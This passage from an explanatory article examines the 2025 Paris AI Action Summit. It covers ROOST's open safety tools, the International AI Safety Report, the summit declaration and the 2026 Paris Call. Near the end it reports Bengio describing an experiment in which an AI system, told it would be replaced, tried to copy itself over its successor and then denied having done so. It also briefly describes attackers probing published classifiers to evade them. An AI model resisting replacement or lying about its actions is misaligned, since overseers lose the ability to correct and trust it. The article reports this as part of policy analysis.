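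AFP's *Tech players announce launch of safety tools for AI* (2025) placed ROOST's launch "on the sidelines" of the summit. ROOST seems to fit the trust track, whose organisers had promised technical solutions open to everyone, but this does not show that Poupard's group had any part in it. ROOST equally resembles the work of Martin Tisné's track on public interest AI, which dealt with common resources. François, in *Launching ROOST*, called ROOST "a shared commons of open source safety tooling".

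Columbia SIPA called ROOST an AI safety initiative, but most of the harm that such tools address comes from people misusing online services, with or without AI. Online safety and AI safety overlap when a chatbot's answers need filtering or when someone uses an image generator to make abusive pictures. Software for moderating posts does little about a powerful model that its developers can no longer control.

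### How online safety tools work

Moderation software usually begins with detection. To find pictures that investigators have already identified, it computes a short digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a list of known fingerprints. A good fingerprint barely changes when somebody resizes the picture. New material isn't on any list, so a classifier, an AI model trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely it is to break a rule.

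Detection alone is not enough. Suppose users send a million messages a day, 1,000 of which are attempts to groom a child, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 950 real cases and 9,990 innocent messages. Fewer than one in ten flagged messages would be a grooming attempt, so a service that banned everyone flagged would mostly ban the wrong people.

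This is why the next stage is a set of rules that combines the classifier's score with other facts. The company might hide a message at once if its score is very high and the sender is an adult who has written to dozens of children from a day-old account. It might send a message with a middling score to a moderator and ignore one with a low score. Staff need to be able to change these rules quickly, because abusers change their habits as soon as something stops working.

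Human reviewers then see the doubtful cases, preferably the most urgent first, with enough context to judge them. They can remove the message, suspend the account, report a crime or decide that nothing is wrong. The software should record each decision so that users can appeal and the company can find out which rules cause the most mistakes. Well-designed review tools also blur disturbing images until the reviewer chooses to look.

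ROOST wants its infrastructure to be "interoperable", meaning parts from different makers should work together. A small company could then take its classifier from one supplier and its review software from another, and replace either without rebuilding the rest.

### Partners, money and openness

After the launch, ROOST formed a partnership with Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, to work on open-source AI safety, starting with the safety of young people. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, founded Mila. The partnership gives ROOST access to a research community of more than 1,500 people, which would help especially with classifiers, since they go out of date quickly.

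ROOST's list of backers invites some suspicion. Several of them run services on which children come to harm, and a donation costs them less than a strict law would. Some supporters also contrasted the project with regulation. Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that Amanda Brock, head of the open-source industry body OpenUK, contrasted the tools with the "cumbersome and complex" AI Act. This is a bit unfair to both. Free software makes it cheaper for a company to protect its users, but it can't oblige an unwilling company to install it.

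Mozilla saw the mix of companies and philanthropies as a strength because it gives many organisations a stake in the project's success. That bears more on whether the backers will stay than on whether they will use their money to steer the project. Open-source licensing offers some protection against this, since anyone who dislikes the direction can copy the code and continue without the funders, though they would have to find the money to maintain it.

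Publishing the tools also carries a risk. An abuser with a copy of a classifier can privately test messages against it until one gets through, which is an evasion attack of the kind ANSSI described. The usual reply is that a company can publish its software but keep its rules, thresholds and lists of fingerprints secret, while outsiders who read the code find mistakes in it. This works well for review software and for the program that applies the rules, but it is less convincing for a classifier, because the published model is what the attacker needs. A small service is still probably better off with an imperfect public classifier than with nothing.

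## Did the Paris summit sideline AI safety?

The Paris summit largely sidelined AI safety. Safety was the main subject at Bletchley Park, but in Paris it shared one of five tracks with cybersecurity, disinformation and discrimination, and the leaders gave it one short paragraph in their declaration. It was still on the programme, although some critics wrote that the organisers had cut it altogether.

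### The International AI Safety Report in Paris

The International AI Safety Report is a good test of the charge, because governments launched it at the first summit and expected it to inform the third. More than 30 countries, including France, China and the United States, mandated the report, and the British government ran its secretariat, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. Bengio led a team of 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). They published the report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened.

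The experts found that the most advanced models could write increasingly sophisticated programs, spot security flaws and match people with doctorates on tests in biology, chemistry and physics. They sorted the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, from bias to a possible loss of control; and systemic effects on jobs, privacy and the environment. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and Bengio said this was why they interpreted the risks differently. They made no policy recommendations.

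Bengio presented the report on Thursday 6 February at the École normale supérieure, where Poupard had completed his doctorate 25 years earlier. Bengio went well beyond the report's text in comments quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, calling for heavier regulation and saying he was most scared that humanity could disappear within ten years.

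Bengio presented the report again on 11 February, the day the heads of state and government held their plenary at the Grand Palais. The think tank Renaissance Numérique organised this event, and the law firm August Debouzy hosted it. *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025) lists the other speakers, who came from Microsoft, the OECD, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither account of Bengio's talks mentions Poupard, and there is no sign that he helped to write the report, which governments had initiated months before his contact group first met.

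Two commentaries for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, contained the strongest complaints about how the summit treated the report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that France had sidelined the scientists while banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

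The choice of venues supports the view that the summit sidelined AI safety. The report was presented at a university and a law firm, which are respectable venues, but the presidents and prime ministers were meeting elsewhere. In France's defence, the organisers had set aside the first two days of the week for science, so a talk on 6 February fitted their plan. It is harder to explain why the leaders left the report out of their declaration, since Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, had welcomed it in January and said it would inform "crucial discussions" at the summit.

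An account of the summit on the website of AI for Good, a United Nations platform, called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's preference for tools over rules. According to the same account, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read").

### What became of the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. They also accepted outside evaluation in principle and agreed, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) points out that each company would set that threshold itself, so a company could keep the promise while still accepting a high level of risk.

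The organisers of the trust track had said that the summit would take stock of these commitments. *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (interface, 2025) records an hour-long panel on the commitments on the morning of 10 February. John McDermid, who directs a centre for AI safety at the University of York, spoke on the panel and said it took place in the Grand Palais, at the "summit proper". Campos and Touzet's claim that the programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies is therefore too strong.

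But the stocktaking was modest. The five panellists were a Japanese vice-minister, McDermid, a policy researcher from interface, and executives from Cohere and AMD Silo AI. Nobody on the panel came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the companies with the most to answer for. McDermid (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* that the panel reached no firm conclusions but welcomed the idea of borrowing expertise from engineers who work on other safety-critical software.

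McDermid also wrote that many leading developers had published or updated their frameworks at the summit. He named none of them, and added that nobody had yet seen how they would keep their promises. Counting published frameworks does not show whether companies follow them. A proper review would have compared the companies' thresholds, examined the tests they ran, and checked whether any company had ever delayed a model because of the results.

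Most of the detailed discussion seems to have happened elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a RUSI commentary that companies' frameworks and new security threats were discussed at "hastily organised" meetings in hotels around Paris. The OECD's calendar supports his account of the location, because it listed an event with a panel on safety at the leading laboratories separately from the invitation-only programme at the Grand Palais. The OECD also advertised that event in advance, which suggests that at least one such meeting was not so hastily organised.

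His broader claim that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk is an exaggeration, as the panel and ANSSI's crisis exercise show. It is closer to true of the speeches. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) found optimism dominant among politicians as well as executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

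### The declaration

Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's office published the full text and the list of signatories.

The fifth of the summit statement's six paragraphs is devoted to trust and safety and is three sentences long. The signatories first affirm that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then "commend" the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Finally, they promise to keep addressing the risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency.

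The signatories commended the earlier meetings but only noted the promises companies had made at them. Diplomats generally use "note" to record that something exists without endorsing it. The signatories set no deadline, asked for no tests and did not say which companies had kept their promises.

The Paris text did not mention loss of control, cyberattacks or weapons. At Bletchley Park, governments had warned of "catastrophic" harm and of problems in keeping AI aligned with what people intend. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, concluded that the Paris text contained no substantial commitments to AI safety, which is correct if the text is judged on its wording alone.

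The International AI Safety Report covered jobs, privacy and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control, so it was useful to almost every track. France's wish for a broader agenda therefore does not explain why the leaders ignored it. The signatories promised to help launch a new scientific panel on AI at the United Nations, but did not mention the one that had just reported.

The declaration also left out the security work of Poupard's track. The signatories listed several concrete results: a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on employment. These correspond to the work of other tracks. The declaration does not mention ANSSI's risk analysis, although it was finished and public four days before the leaders met, had wide international support, and did not discuss robots taking over.

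### Why Washington and London refused

The British government said it did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Torchio also quoted a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, as saying that the initiative was not in the country's interest. The national security objection fits the critics' case well, since the text contains nothing on AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons.

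Campos and Touzet took the refusal as a sign that Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley Park. That reading became harder to sustain within days, when the British government, which was worried about national security, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

US Vice-President JD Vance opened his speech by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported widespread speculation that the United States had refused to sign the summit's declaration partly because of its language on diversity and inclusion. He also cited a report in *The Times* that Washington had stipulated that the declaration should not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations.

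If that report was right, the Americans got at most one of the three. The declaration does not mention existential risk, but it refers to the United Nations several times and has a paragraph on AI's energy use. This also makes it hard to assign blame for what is missing, since the French may have dropped stronger language to keep American support or may never have written any. A draft had leaked by the first morning, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described it as already vague, with only the most cursory reference to the aims of Bletchley Park.

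France itself chose the wider agenda. The contact groups for the five tracks began meeting in summer 2024, months before Donald Trump won the presidential election in November. American pressure may have weakened the declaration, but it cannot explain why safety was only part of one track.

### The case for a wider agenda

Anne Bouverot, who ran the preparations, did not deny that France had moved away from safety. In a podcast quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), she explained that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which she thought held people back. She also said the organisers used the word "action" because, after two summits, they wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet".

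Her first reason describes safety work fairly, and in giving it she comes close to admitting that the summit sidelined that work. Her second is more persuasive in principle, but it supports the critics' position as well as France's, because the critics also wanted action, in the form of tests and firm commitments from companies.

A better defence is that the earlier summits had left most of the world out. The organisers counted only seven countries that took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 that took part in none. A government in the second group may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about how an American laboratory tests its next model. Attendance and signatures support this argument. Twenty-eight countries backed the Bletchley declaration, and 58 backed the Paris one, although the Paris text was easier to sign because it committed governments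 to very little.

The French government had not always treated extreme risks from AI as science fiction. Neuillé noted that in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, France and China issued a joint declaration that addressed safety and existential risks from AI. Nine months later, France hosted the Paris summit, where delegates walked past banners about science fiction.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought the change was overdue. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he argued that politicians had adopted the phrase "AI safety" because its vagueness let them talk about real dangers while placating people who feared human extinction. He wanted governments to drop the speculative fears and concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks and bias. He thought the United States and Britain missed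 an opportunity by not signing the summit declaration.

However, the declaration barely addresses the dangers MacCarthy considered real. Of those he listed, its trust and safety paragraph covers only disinformation, which it calls information integrity. Anyone who shared his priorities had about as much reason to be disappointed as Bengio did. The trust track's work on cybersecurity and foreign disinformation was much closer to what MacCarthy wanted, which is a defence of Poupard's track but not of the summit's leaders.

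ANSSI took a more careful position, calling for an objective assessment of the risks. That approach works well for ordinary cyberattacks, where investigators have decades of cases to learn from, but it is less helpful for a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. At the law firm on 11 February, Bengio described recent experiments in which an AI system read that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself over the replacement, and then denied having done so. MacCarthy could answer that a staged experiment is a long way from a catastrophe. Bengio worried that more capable systems might do the same thing undetected. They could both claim to be following the evidence and still disagree about how much of it a government should wait for before acting.

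### Loss of control returns in 2026

The critics also disagreed about what to do next. In a RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet took up a proposal to split future summits into two tracks, one on governing the most advanced models and the other on using AI in the public interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards the goals of Bletchley Park, because that would mix subjects that people understand better separately. He wanted a dedicated process for safety and security, with a narrower focus and American support.

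India hosted its summit in February 2026, and a second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared the same year. But the clearest reversal of the 2025 Paris declaration came from Paris on 9 November 2026, when President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers most of what the leaders had left out in 2025.

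| | Summit declaration, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No mention | One of the risks that signatories will evaluate |
| Misuse | Information integrity only | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Testing | No commitment | Shared methods, with public results unless they are sensitive |
| Shutting models down | No commitment | Developers must be able to halt models they control, even during training |
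| Serious incidents | No commitment | Common categories and faster warnings between companies and governments |
| Whistleblowers | No commitment | Confidential channels, with protection from retaliation |
| Deadlines and penalties | None | None |

MacCarthy had hoped that the Paris summit would marginalise existential risk "once and for all". By late 2026 the French president and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a text about models that people might not be able to control.

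The promises have large gaps. Developers promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate" and a reference to existing practices. A company that allows no independent testing could argue that it has complied. The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which means little in a country without such standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the document was weak, and pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits.

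Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and says the list is still open. Technomedia reported that a day later the French list had grown to twelve states, and that Britain and Japan had joined the discussion but not signed. The Dutch government published a list of nine the same day that included both countries. Canada's version of the text lacks the word "verification", which the French and Dutch versions include among the most urgent priorities.

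Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI, which had all made commitments in Seoul, are also missing from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected a narrower focus on safety to make American support easier to win, but in November 2026 it secured only the participation of the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. France had also replaced a text so undemanding that dozens of governments could sign it with a more serious one that covers only some of the companies building the most powerful models.

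Technomedia asked who could make a developer postpone a launch if an independent test found a danger. The Paris Call gives nobody that power. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires standardised tests and incident reports from providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Elsewhere, any delay depends on national law and on whether the company chooses to wait.
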